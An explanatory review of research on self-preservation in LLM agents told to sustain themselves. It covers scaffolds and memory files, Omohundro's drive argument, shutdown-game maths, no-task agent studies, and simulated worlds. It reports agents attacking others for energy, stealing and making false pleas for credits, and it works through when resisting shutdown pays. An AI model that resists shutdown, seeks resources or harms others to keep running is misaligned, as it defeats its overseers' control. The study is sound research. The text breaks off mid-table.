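# Self-preservation in AI agents that are told to sustain themselves

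## What it means to frame an agent as self-sustaining

An LLM agent is a large language model that runs in a loop with tools, which let it search the web, write and run code, send messages and, in some set-ups, spend money. The operator is the person or group that sets the agent up, pays for it and can stop it. Usually, the operator gives the agent a task and switches it off when the task is over. Some researchers and hobbyists instead tell the agent that it is alive, that it must earn what it costs to run, or that it will die when its budget runs out, and then leave it running to see what it does.

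Researchers usually call the behaviour they look for in these agents self-preservation, a term that covers quite different kinds of behaviour. Self-continuation, the broadest kind, is anything that makes the agent more likely to keep running, whatever the cause. It includes cutting its own costs and repairing a crashed program it depends on. Resource seeking is trying to obtain money, computing power, accounts or access. Shutdown resistance is acting to prevent or delay a stop, which does not include merely writing that it would rather go on.

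*SurvAIval* (2026), a study of tool-using agents, defines self-preservation somewhat more broadly than shutdown resistance. Under its definition, an agent preserves itself if it blocks, delays or undoes a move to shut it down, replace it, restrict it or retrain it, and can therefore keep working towards its goal. The definition depends on what the agent does and treats its stated reason as separate information, because a model's written reasoning can differ from what drives its actions. An agent that pays its own hosting bill does not meet this definition, because nobody was trying to stop it.

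### What runs, and when

The model itself is a large file of numbers and a procedure for continuing a text. A program sends some text, a server computes a reply, and the computation ends, so nothing in the model waits or plans between requests. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the developers' guide to using the company's Claude models directly, describes this as "stateless" because the program has to send the whole conversation with every request. A developer may also write the earlier replies in that conversation instead of using the model's own. Anthropic is also testing threads, which hold the conversation on its side and expire five minutes after the last request, but a thread is only stored text.

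Any continuity an agent has comes from its scaffold, the software around the model that includes its loop, tools, memory and schedule. OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold, is a useful example because its documentation is public and several experimenters build on it. According to OpenClaw's *System prompt* documentation, the scaffold assembles a new system prompt for every run, the standing text that defines the model's identity, permissions and purpose. The scaffold copies a few plain text files from the agent's folder into this prompt, including one for identity, one for operating rules and one for long-term memory. By default, it copies at most 12,000 characters from any one file and 60,000 in total. The agent's daily notes mostly stay on disk until the agent searches for them.

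The scaffold sends the prompt and the conversation to the model. If the model's reply requests a tool, the scaffold runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. This loop continues until the model replies without requesting a tool. A tool can write to the files that the scaffold will copy into the next prompt. The agent's trace is the full record of prompts, reasoning, tool calls and results.

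Without a heartbeat, the agent acts only when somebody writes to it. A heartbeat is a timer that wakes the agent at intervals without a human message. The default interval in OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* is 30 minutes, or 48 wakings a day. The stock instruction tells the agent to follow any notes left for it, not to revive old tasks from past chats, and to answer with a fixed code if nothing needs attention. With a broader instruction, the same timer keeps the agent busy all night. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, by Northeastern University researchers who run several OpenClaw agents, describes one such case of self-continuation, in which nobody had threatened the agents. After a restart wiped out some software that the browser needed, they reinstalled it and wrote a start-up script so that the fault would not recur.

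"Stopping the agent" can mean cancelling the timer, revoking the key that gives access to the model, deleting the files, swapping in another model or letting the account run out of money. Cancelling the timer loses very little. If the operator restarts it a month later with the same files, the next call to the model will look much as it would have anyway, apart from the date. If the operator deletes the memory files but leaves the timer running, the agent continues with none of its history. An agent that "wants to survive" would have to be trying to avoid one of these in particular, and experimenters do not always specify which.

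### An identity, a condition and a memory

A self-sustaining framing is any wording or mechanism that presents an agent's continued running as the agent's own concern. The fullest versions combine an identity statement, a survival condition and a memory that the agent may rewrite. Each has a different function, and an operator can use any one without the others.

The identity statement consists only of words. For *OpenLife*, for instance, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) replaced the stock description of a "personal assistant" with "artificial life, living in the real world". The stock text is not quite neutral either. OpenClaw's default identity file, the *SOUL.md template*, opens with a denial that the agent is a chatbot and the line "You're becoming someone", so even an experimenter who keeps the defaults gives the model something to build a character on.

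A survival condition is a rule under which the agent stops running unless it keeps some quantity, such as energy, tokens or money, above zero. With money, the rule is simple bookkeeping. If $B_t$ is the balance on day $t$, $R_t$ the day's income and $C_t$ the day's costs, then

$$B_{t+1} = B_t + R_t - C_t,$$

and the agent stops when $B$ reaches zero. Suppose that each waking costs five cents and the heartbeat comes every half hour. The agent burns $2.40 a day, and $72 lasts it 30 days. To last 60 days it can earn $1.20 a day, or it can sleep twice as long between wakings. The first is resource seeking, while the second is plain thrift, and a score that counts only days survived cannot tell them apart.

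To run indefinitely, an agent has to break even. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write this condition as $\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\text{op}}$, meaning that expected revenue over some period must at least cover the operating cost. They break that cost down into model calls, outside tools, servers, transaction fees and the waste from failures and retries. They also point out that a solvent agent can still be easy to stop. An agent that covers its costs but runs on a single host stops when that host goes down.

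In a trivial sense, every agent is under a survival condition because somebody has to pay for it, which is why Qu and colleagues call today's agents resource-dependent. The condition becomes part of a framing when the operator shows the agent its balance and leaves the agent to act on it. An operator can also announce a shutdown that no code enforces, or enforce one that the prompt never mentions. Only an announced shutdown can influence the model's choices through the prompt, though an agent with access to its own accounts may find out about an unannounced one.

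The default identity file also describes the agent's files as its memory ("They're how you persist") and invites the agent to revise the identity file itself, provided that it tells the user. OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md*, the default file of operating rules, states that "mental notes" do not survive a restart but files do. What the agent writes therefore becomes part of its standing instructions in later runs. If the agent adds a passing remark to the identity file about wanting to go on, that remark can shape every later run. After some weeks, the operator who wrote the first version may have to reread the file to know what it contains.

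A stock OpenClaw assistant has an identity text and a rewritable memory but no survival condition, and its system prompt includes a short reminder not to seek power or get around oversight. OpenClaw describes such reminders as advisory, meaning that they guide the model but don't enforce anything. Enforcement has to come from containment, which means external limits on what the agent can reach, spend and copy, and on how long it runs. A creature in a simulated world might have only a survival condition. If an experimenter changes the identity, the survival condition and the memory together, the result cannot show which of them mattered.

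### Survival as the goal and survival as a means

An agent whose prompt tells it to stay alive is following instructions when it tries to do so. Its behavior may show how competent it is and how far it will go, but it does not show that self-preservation arises without being assigned. The more worrying claim in AI safety is that an agent with some quite different goal will come to protect itself as a means to that goal. This is called instrumental self-preservation.

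The classic argument comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper published in a conference volume in February 2008, uses "drives" for tendencies that will be present in advanced AI systems "unless explicitly counteracted". The transcript of a talk from March 2008, which Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, put online a year later, gives the reasoning in a form that is easy to follow:

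1. An intelligent system tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. How engineers built it does not matter.
2. A system with inconsistent preferences wastes its resources. One that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles. A system that can examine and alter itself has reason to remove such faults.
3. In the limit it behaves as an expected-utility maximiser. It attaches a number to each possible outcome, weights the numbers by probability, and picks the action with the highest total.
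4. Let the goal be to play chess. A robot that somebody has turned off plays no more chess, so futures in which it is off score very low.
5. Actions that allow the switching-off therefore score low as well, and the robot will act to prevent it.
6. Nothing in steps 4 and 5 depends on chess. Almost any goal would do.

Resource seeking arises in the same way, since more computing power and money help with most goals. *The Off-Switch Game* models a robot that can disable its own off switch. It likewise attributes the incentive for self-preservation to the agent's objective rather than a built-in instinct, because a rational agent cannot achieve its objective once it is switched off.

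In a restatement five years after the talk, Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, added that the robot might even kill to protect itself, because nothing in its utility function gives murder a negative weight. That conclusion depends on how little the robot's goal includes. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that even if survival helps with a wide range of goals, agents with those goals will not necessarily pursue it, because they may have other goals, such as respecting people's preferences, that can weigh against it. Predicting whether an agent will pursue survival requires knowing all its goals and how it weighs them. The objection seems to fit LLM agents particularly well, because their training and prompts give them many aims, usually including doing as the operator asks.

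*The Veto Variable* (2026) reports an analysis by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow of what an agent with randomly selected desires would choose. Gallow found some bias towards keeping one's desires intact and towards choices that leave more choices open later, but no bias towards survival, giving it no "better than even odds". *The Veto Variable* argues that no such bias is necessary, because if a goal takes time, a shutdown before the time is up lowers the chance of attaining it as a matter of logic rather than statistics. The two points are compatible, since a randomly selected desire may not require the agent to exist, whereas a job given by an operator nearly always does until it is finished.

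*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts the resulting condition in one line. Write $\pi_{\text{cont}}$ for a policy of keeping going, $\pi_{\text{stop}}$ for one of accepting the interruption, and $h$ for everything that has happened so far. The agent's criterion favours continuing when

$$V(\pi_{\text{cont}} \mid h) > V(\pi_{\text{stop}} \mid h),$$

with the costs of each policy counted in. The inequality can fail because the task is complete, because another system will take over, or because the criterion itself gives weight to authorised interruption. Even where it holds, it describes a preference. Resistance also takes an available action that would affect the shutdown, and a policy of using it.

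Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, concedes that the argument does not apply to some "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off, but dismisses these as irrelevant to most real systems. Even an agent with that goal may preserve itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent whose users want it to shut down. If the agent has come to treat useful steps towards the shutdown as rewarding in themselves, it may stay on to keep taking them. Self-preservation has then become an end that no one assigned, which is a different mechanism from Omohundro's.

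### A worked example: 5% a day against 4%

Suppose that on any given day there is a chance $p = 0.05$ that the operator stops the agent. The expected running time, counting the last day, is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} k\,p\,(1-p)^{k-1} = \frac{1}{p} = 20 \text{ days}.$$

Suppose the agent can lower its daily chance of being shut down from 5% to 4%, either by hiding its costs from the operator or by doing work that the operator wants to keep paying for. Its expected running time rises from 20 days to $1/0.04 = 25$ days, so an agent whose goal is to keep running gains five days. For an agent that needs one more day to finish its work, the probability of finishing rises only from 0.95 to 0.96, and once the work is done the lower chance of shutdown gains it nothing.

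An agent that has $n$ days of work left and gets no credit for a partly finished job has a $(1-p)^n$ chance of finishing, where $p$ is the daily chance of being stopped. The last column of the table assumes that trying to lower $p$ may itself get the agent stopped immediately, and shows how large that risk can be before the attempt is no longer worth making.

| What the agent is after | At 5% a day | At 4% a day | Gain | Largest risk worth running |
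|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work already done | – | – | nothing | none |
| Finish 1 day of work | 95.0% | 96.0% | 1.0 point | 1.0% |
| Finish 10 days of work | 59.9% | 66.5% | 6.6 points | 9.9% |
| Finish 22 days of work | 32.4% | 40.7% | 8.4 points | 20.6% |
| Keep running | 20 days | 25 days | 5 days | 20.0% |

The agent told to survive will accept nearly twenty times as much risk as the agent with one day of work. The gap shrinks as the job gets longer and disappears at about 22 days. In theory, then, giving an agent a long or open-ended project creates much the same incentive as telling it to survive.

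Thorstad sets out in detail a model by the philosopher Elliott Thornley in which an agent can either leave a shutdown button alone or act to make it less likely that somebody presses it. The probability of a press is $g$ if the agent leaves the button alone and $f$ if it acts. In the example, $g$ is 0.05 and $f$ is 0.04. Thornley proves that the agent will reliably act to reduce the probability if it prefers, even slightly, what it expects to happen when nobody presses the button. If it prefers the other outcome, it will press the button itself. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent cares only about results and not about whether it has tampered with the button, so the theorem would not apply to an agent trained to care about tampering.

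The arithmetic in the table assumes that the daily chance stays the same, that each day is independent of the last, and that the operator does not later notice the manoeuvre and respond to it. It also assumes that a stop is final and nobody else finishes the job, which is often false of LLM agents because an operator can restart one from its files. The agent is assumed to have no other goals, and so to give no weight to the operator's wish to stop it. The last assumption, that the agent does whatever has the highest expected value, is probably the weakest. A language model produces the next piece of text that its training and prompt make likely, and it is an open question whether that amounts to maximising anything.

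### Viability, and why some researchers want agents with something at stake

Safety researchers see a self-preserving agent as a hazard, but researchers in artificial life, who study lifelike behaviour in software, robots and other media, have been trying to build one for decades. Here, a system is viable as long as the things it depends on stay within the range in which it can continue to exist. Masumori and colleagues trace their version of the idea from W. Ross Ashby's cybernetics in the 1950s to Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who characterised life by autopoiesis, or self-production. On that account, a living thing is an organisation of processes that keeps producing itself, whatever it is made of. Later writers, including Ezequiel Di Paolo, added that such a system's activity is good or bad by the system's own standard, which is whether the activity helps it continue. A bacterium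 that swims towards sugar is doing well by that standard, and no observer has to set it a task.

An ordinary LLM agent lacks that standard, because a person defines its task and judges the result. Masumori and colleagues call this automation, and reserve "autonomy" for agents whose norms come from what they need to persist. This is why their agent has a budget. If every call to the model costs money and an empty account means death, some actions become better or worse for the agent itself. This is also why the agent runs on the open internet, since most earlier work on self-maintaining systems used small worlds whose rules and resources the researcher had fixed in advance.

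It is doubtful that a budget can give an agent a stake in its own survival like that of a living cell. A cell that stops maintaining itself falls apart, whereas an agent that runs out of budget stops only because of a rule that its operator wrote and can waive. The agent also doesn't make the model or the servers it runs on. Masumori and colleagues accept part of this and don't claim that their agents are autopoietic or fully autonomous. The stake is also presented to the model largely as text that gives a balance and states what happens at zero. A model trained on a lot of fiction about machines facing death may respond to that text for reasons that have little to do with viability.

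## Agents given no task and no survival condition

To judge how telling an agent to sustain itself changes its behavior, researchers need to know what it does without that instruction. Szeider's *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), a study from TU Wien, comes closest to providing this baseline. Szeider gave six of that year's leading models no task and ran each one three times, for a total of 18 runs of ten cycles each.

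### Eighteen runs with nothing to do

A cycle ends when the model completes a response. The scaffold then calls the model again with the full history of messages and thoughts, and the last response serves as a private note from the agent to itself. The agent has a memory of named entries that it can write, read, search and delete. It can also message the operator, who gives minimal replies. For safety, Szeider gave it no way to run code or act on anything outside the experiment. The system prompt includes the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want".

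Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns. In seven, the agent gave itself a project and worked through it. In one of these, OpenAI's o3 started with ant colonies, came up with a routing algorithm in which simulated ants also leave a repellent scent, and wrote a program to test it. It could not run the program, so in the last cycle it checked the code by hand and found four bugs. In four other runs, the agent experimented on itself. A Gemini agent predicted that its first action in cycle 9 would be a message to the operator, but it began the cycle by rereading its notes about itself and recorded the prediction as false. In the remaining seven runs, the agent philosophized about its own nature.

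| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy | Messages to operator per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7.7 |

Szeider calls the behaviour of the OpenAI models and of Opus deterministic, but three runs per model are little evidence for that. Every model also ran at a temperature of 0.2 or lower. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words, so the low setting may explain some of the agreement between runs. Grok, however, produced all three patterns even at a temperature of zero.

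### One run, from the Ship of Theseus to a finite game

The first of the three Opus runs comes closest to the subject of survival. In cycle 1 the agent wrote that it was both the experiment and the experimenter, and planned to start with the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners have replaced every plank. By cycle 4 it had applied the puzzle to itself ("My identity might be better understood as a jazz improvisation than a ship"). It had also moved on to Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells in which simple rules produce complicated patterns, and then to Gödel's incompleteness theorems. The operator questioned whether Gödel was relevant, and the agent conceded that it tended to make connections because they were attractive.

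In cycles 5 to 7, the agent turned to integrated information theory, a scientific theory of consciousness, and asked what type of consciousness it might have. It suggested a "punctuated, cycle-based" one. Towards the end, it described its conversation with the operator in terms of game theory and asked what the win condition was. The operator replied, "Not an infinite game since I'm mortal". The agent then wrote that the operator's mortality added urgency because "wasted cycles can't be recovered", and concluded that being finite might give the exchange more meaning.

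The agent wrote the line about wasted cycles in response to a human's remark about their own death, and it didn't ask for more cycles. Without that context, the line seems to express a machine's dread of its own end. Szeider's operator was supposed to say as little as possible, but one short reply supplied the theme of the run's conclusion.

### No attempt to persist, and little opportunity

Szeider reports that no agent in the 18 runs asked for more capabilities, complained about the limits of its tools, tried to persist beyond the session or wrote anything negative about its discontinuous existence. The paper covers this in two sentences and does not describe how Szeider searched the transcripts for these behaviors.

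The agents could not buy anything, copy themselves or open an account, so the fact that they did none of these things is no evidence about resource seeking. They could, however, ask the operator for a larger memory, web access or a longer run. The averages in the table add up to 79 messages to the operator, and none contained a request for more capabilities. This is modest evidence that the agents were not seeking resources.

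The agents also had no shutdown to resist. The published prompt doesn't give the number of cycles, and it describes the scaffold as calling the agent again every time it finishes. An agent that strongly preferred to keep running would have had no reason to think it was about to stop.

The small number of runs also limits the conclusion. If a behaviour occurs in a fraction $q$ of runs, the chance of seeing none of it in $n$ independent runs is $(1-q)^n$. With 18 runs, this chance is above 5% for any $q$ below about 15%. With the three runs of a single model, it is above 5% for any $q$ below about 63%. A model that tried to persist in half of its runs on average would therefore have a 12.5% chance of showing no attempt in three runs.

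The prompt still frames the agent's situation. It includes the sentence "You exist in cycles", describes the agent's memories as persistent and calls the agent autonomous. In the previous section's terms, it gives the agent an identity statement and a rewritable memory but no survival condition. When the agent writes about identity over time, it may only be continuing a topic from the prompt. Researchers can therefore use this design to observe whether agents write about continuity, but not to determine why they do.

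### What an agent's remarks about itself are worth

A further test in the same study suggests that such talk changes easily. Szeider had each of the six models continue each of the 18 histories as if it were its own, and rate its own experience from 1 (none) to 10 (as rich as a mature human's). Grok 4 gave itself an average of 1.0 when it continued its own histories and 9.3 when it continued those of Claude Sonnet 4, though only the preceding text differed. Agreement between the six models was low, with a correlation of 0.23.

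The follow-up, *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026), tested this more directly. Four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, had to submit data to a system that rejected every submission. With each tool call, they had to rate their own distress from 1 to 7. One tool did nothing, but was described as clearing accumulated "strain" and returning the model to a neutral state. The models' ratings fell by 1.17 points on average after they used it, although the task was still impossible and none of the 200 runs succeeded. A tool with a neutral description had a much smaller effect. In two of the four models, the effect persisted even when they were told to ignore such language and report only on their progress.

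The software required these ratings, and Szeider leaves open whether unprompted remarks behave the same way. They are probably not much more stable, since a few words in a tool description moved the ratings by more than a point, and telling an agent to sustain itself gives the model much more text than that. An agent's statement that it wants to continue is therefore weak evidence unless its actions support it.

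### An agent in a folder with its own source code

In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and let it run code and read, write and list files in the folder that contained its own program. In each run, the agent set itself a task, solved it, and saved what it chose to a file that later runs could consult. The system prompt encouraged it to be curious and explore.

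Without a user to direct it, the agent wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a temperature converter and several programs for testing whether a number is a perfect square. Nachkov and colleagues attribute this to the training data, where such exercises are common. The agent often set itself the same task again because it had not recorded completing it. It also failed to save the user's feedback, so any change of direction lasted only about one run. The tasks became more varied when the prompt encouraged the agent to record the task, the action and the outcome together.

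In the result most relevant to self-preservation, the model was asked to find the program of "an agent" in the folder and predict the user's next query. It located the main file, found the list of queries in it and answered correctly. It failed when the question was about itself, apparently because it did not recognize the code as its own. An agent like this could damage or copy its own program by accident, but it could hardly set out to protect it. The observations are qualitative, with no counts, and come from a model with four billion parameters, far smaller than the models Szeider used. They show that access to one's own files is not enough for self-preservation, but they don't show what a stronger model would do with the same access.

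### Larger and later repeats

Changkun Ou, an engineer and researcher in human-AI interaction, ran a similar experiment, giving agents a clean computer and telling them only to decide for themselves what to do. *Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments* (Ou, 2026) reports that each time Ou started again from scratch, Anthropic's Claude built the Game of Life and OpenAI's Codex built a to-do list app. Neither program had anything to do with keeping the agent running. Each agent kept adding to its program for 42 rounds, until the code was close to unmaintainable. Claude's choice seems best explained by the Game of Life's popularity as a programming exercise, and Szeider's Opus agent had drifted towards it too. Ou, however, is tempted to see a link between the choice and self-maintaining systems of the kind Maturana and Varela described.

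The closest thing to a large-scale repeat is *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026), which gave ten models open-ended prompts such as "Do what you want." and "You have no assigned task." Of these runs, 750 took place in a nearly empty folder and 1,800 in folders of invented public-service records, such as a hospital's staffing tables. The agents could read and write files, run restricted code and end the run by calling a "finish" action. Runs could last up to 50 turns among the records and up to 100 in the nearly empty folder, but comparisons between the two settings count only the first 50.

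The agents mostly read. They produced a file or a task of their own in 18.7% of runs with the records available and in 16.0% of runs with the nearly empty folder. In about a third of the runs with records, the agent wrote that it needed an instruction. Attempts to test the limits of the environment were rare and mostly consisted of puzzling over blocked software imports. Kozachek and Srivastava did not measure self-preservation, and most of their models are small or date from 2024 and 2025, so their study is more a repeat of the open-ended prompt than a test of the newest systems.

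One model, Claude Sonnet 4, appears in both studies. In Szeider's runs it wrote philosophy once and experimented on itself twice. In the public-service folders it typically read each file once, wrote a summary and stopped. The two set-ups can't be compared cleanly because they differ in tools, temperature and prompt. Still, Szeider's references to cycles and persistent memories are a likelier cause of the difference than an empty environment alone, since across the ten models Kozachek and Srivastava found slightly less reflection in the nearly empty folder (1.97 turns per run) than among the records (2.91).

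The "finish" action also shows that run length can be a misleading measure of self-continuation. In one pair of runs with the same prompt and files, Claude Sonnet 4 ended its run at turn 9, while a Mistral model repeated the same actions for all 50 turns and at the end was rereading the file it had opened at the start. A score based on run length would be far higher for the Mistral model, though nothing suggests that it was trying to keep going.

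Small changes of wording had large effects. Kozachek and Srivastava rephrased the open prompts without changing their meaning and reran two models. In the education scenario, Qwen2.5-7B wrote that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs with "Do what you want.", 0% with one rewording and 100% with another. In the nearly empty folder, rewording reduced one model's attempts to test its limits from around three turns per run to almost none. A comparison between a survival prompt and a neutral one therefore needs several wordings of each, because the particular wording may cause any difference between a single pair.

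### A free week with a retirement in it

Newer models have also had free time with real computers and internet access. In the AI Village, a long-running public experiment, AI Digest gives models from different companies their own computers, a shared chat and usually a common goal. The agents have also had several "holidays" between goals. During the first, in May 2025, they wrote a 160-sentence science-fiction story together. AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025) describes a free week in which some agents built dashboards or cleared their inboxes, Claude Opus 4.5 corresponded with people about AI consciousness, and the group produced an 11,000-word protocol for managing memory.

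AI Digest's *Pick your own goal* (2026) describes a free week in February 2026 when an organiser told the agents that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had been in the village for 293 days, would leave later that week because Anthropic was withdrawing the model. The organiser also urged them to keep working and not to wait around. Eight agents responded with essays on AI retirement, handbook pages about succession, a collection of lessons from the 293 days and farewell messages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet contributed templates to an archive of the village's history.

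The account mentions no attempt by any agent to delay the retirement or keep a copy of the model running. But another Claude model wrote the account and warned that it might contain inaccuracies, and a summary of several days' work by a dozen agents could easily leave out a single protest. The agents couldn't have reversed Anthropic's decision, but they could have objected in public, since at least one of them was publishing articles on Substack that week. Instead, they made a record of the retiring model's work, which is not self-continuation because it does nothing to keep the model running.

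## Simulated worlds in which agents can run out of energy

In a simulated world, an experimenter can impose a survival condition without spending real money or giving the agent anything real to damage. Every action uses some energy, and an agent that runs out leaves the simulation. These agents can die and can act to prevent it, unlike Szeider's agents, which had no way to die and few ways to act on any wish to continue. Researchers can therefore watch for self-continuation and resource seeking. They learn little about shutdown resistance, because usually nobody is trying to stop the agent.

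### A grid with food and no instructions

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, built a world modelled on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple creatures search a grid for sugar. In their version, the creatures are LLM agents on a grid of 30 by 30 squares. At each step, an agent uses one unit of energy to stay still or two to move to a neighbouring square, and one more if it sends a message. It gains 50 units when it steps onto an energy source. An agent that runs out of energy dies and disappears from the grid.

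The agent can also give energy to another agent nearby, attack it and take its energy, or use 150 units to produce an offspring. It sees only a small area around itself and keeps notes from the last three steps. The prompt lists the rules, the agent's surroundings and its current state, but no goal. The agent therefore must meet a condition to survive but has hardly any identity or memory, unlike the OpenLife agents that the same group later ran on the open internet.

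Every model gathered energy when it was alone on the grid, and the best, GPT-4.1, reached nearly 3,000 units over 200 steps. All of them did two to three times better when the prompt gave the positions of food as coordinates than when it showed a text map. How long an agent lasts in such a world therefore depends partly on how well the model interprets spatial information.

In a separate run, agents based on GPT-4o-mini reproduced until the population was growing exponentially, which Masumori and Ikegami take as a sign of "intrinsic reproductive drives". But at every step the agent had to choose one of six listed actions, and "reproduce" was one of them. An agent that chose at random would also have had offspring when it had enough energy. Masumori and Ikegami compare their agents' movements with a random walk but don't compare reproduction with a random baseline. Reproducing also doesn't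 prolong the parent's life, and it uses as much of the parent's energy as standing still for 150 steps.

### Two agents with 20 units each

The best-known result comes from a much smaller set-up. Two agents stand next to each other with 20 units of energy each, and there is no food anywhere. An agent that stays still lasts about 20 steps. An agent that successfully attacks at step $t$ takes the other's remaining energy, which is at most $20-t$ units, and lasts until about step $40-t$. Killing the other agent at once doubles the attacker's life, and waiting reduces the gain.

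The agents could not fully work this out. In the standard prompt they kept across their experiments, Masumori and Ikegami told the agents that there were energy sources on the grid. In many trials the two agents searched for food together, using two units of energy a step, until both died.

GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and both Gemini 2.5 models in 50%. GPT-4.1, the two smaller OpenAI models and both Claude models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83.3% of trials. Some attackers announced the attack first, as in "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack."

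Masumori and Ikegami then added one sentence to the prompt: "You are a player in a simulation game." GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking. Gemini 2.5 Pro still attacked in half of its trials.

In another test, a single agent had to walk north and collect a treasure within 20 steps. The path was safe in one version and led through poison in the other, where the prompt included a warning that an agent stepping on the poison would "die soon". Four models obeyed in only 33.3% of the poison trials, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always obeyed.

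| Model | Attacked | Attacked with "game" sentence | Gave energy away | Obeyed despite poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 100% |
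| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83.3% | 33.3% |

### How much six trials can support

Every rate in the table is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests very few trials. Masumori and Ikegami don't give the number, but their standard deviations imply that it was six. If only one trial out of $n$ contains any sharing, the standard deviation divided by the mean is $\sqrt{n}$. With the "game" sentence, GPT-4.1-mini shared in one sixth of trials, with a mean of 2.83 and a standard deviation of 6.94. The ratio is 2.45, the square root of six.

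GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the "game" sentence and in one of six with it. By Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, a gap at least that large would occur about 8% of the time if the sentence made no difference. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, which went from three attacks to none, the probability is about 18%. The effect of the sentence may well be real, but somebody should repeat the experiment with a few hundred trials before anyone relies on it.

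The evidence for differences between models is stronger. Five models made no attacks in 30 default trials, six per model, while GPT-4o attacked in five of its six. But a model that attacks in 39% of trials has a 5% chance of making no attacks in six, so these results don't show that any single model is peaceful.

Some of the paper's claims overstate or contradict the results in its tables. Masumori and Ikegami write that aggression emerged "exclusively in larger models" and that attack rates passed 80% in the strongest ones. Only GPT-4o passed 80%. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, the lighter of the two Gemini models, attacked as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also write that Flash was free of aggression only under the default prompt, but their table shows that it attacked only under that prompt. A caption gives Flash's success rate in the poison test as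 100%, but the table gives 83.3%.

The headline drop in obedience, from 100% to 33%, applies to three models. GPT-4o-mini also ended at 33.3%, but it had obeyed in only half of the safe trials, so its drop amounts to a single trial. Models counted as obeying may have done little more than walk into the poison. The three models that always obeyed moved about 6.7 squares north on average in the poison version, compared with 12.7 to 14 in the safe one.

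### Whether "instinct" is the right word

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that the models have survival instincts that nobody programmed into them, and trace these to human writing in the training data. The prompt contains no explicit instruction to survive, but it includes the rule that an agent without energy will "die" and the option to "attack and kill" others. The agent's age appears as "steps survived". At every step, the agent must also describe its "thoughts and feelings" before it picks an action. A model that has to describe the feelings of a starving creature will probably write about wanting to live, and its next action then follows from that text.

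They tested part of this in preliminary runs by replacing "attack and kill" with "attack and eliminate" or plain "attack". The agents behaved much the same, so the word "kill" is unlikely to be the cause, but the other wording stayed in place. Given how much rewording mattered in Kozachek and Srivastava's runs, a proper control for the "game" sentence would test several other added sentences, including some unrelated to games.

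Masumori and Ikegami take the drop in GPT-4o's attacks when it was only playing a game as a sign that the attacks reflect a genuine instinct. The argument is reasonable up to a point, since a person who would fight over food in a famine may be generous in a board game. But other results would also have been easy to explain. Players in survival games often kill each other, so an increase in attacks would have fitted a model that follows the conventions of games. No change, as with Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have fitted an instinct too strong for a sentence to override.

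A more telling problem is that the two tests give conflicting results about which models have the instinct. GPT-4o looks self-preserving in both. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed for energy in half of its trials, yet walked into poison whenever the task required it. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave its energy to a neighbour but mostly refused the poison. The instinct could still explain these results if each model also had some degree of obedience and some reluctance to harm others, but an explanation with three adjustable dispositions per model could fit almost any pattern of results.

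An agent may also refuse to enter the poison for reasons other than a survival instinct. If it expects to die on the way, it can't expect to bring back the treasure, and it may reasonably doubt that whoever gave the order wanted it to die without doing so. Omohundro's argument also leads to refusal, because the agent must survive to complete the task. To distinguish these explanations from an instinct, an experimenter would need a version in which the agent is certain to complete the task and then die.

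### Emergence World: ten agents in a town

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) describe a far more elaborate world, a simulated town with more than 40 locations and over 120 tools. Their company, Emergence AI, built it to study agents over weeks. They ran five copies of the town for 15 days, with ten agents in each. In four of the towns, all the agents used the same model, with a different model for each town. The fifth town had a mixture of the four models. All four models were cheaper variants, not their makers' best.

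An agent's energy falls constantly, and its prompt contains the warning "YOU WILL DIE if it reaches 0%". To recharge, it has to be at home and pay in credits. It starts with three. The legitimate way to earn more is to present its achievements at a regular meeting, where the other agents vote on who deserves a grant. It can also ask others for credits or steal them. An agent also dies if at least 70% of the town votes to remove it.

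| Town | Alive after 15 days | Crimes | Verified false pleas for credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
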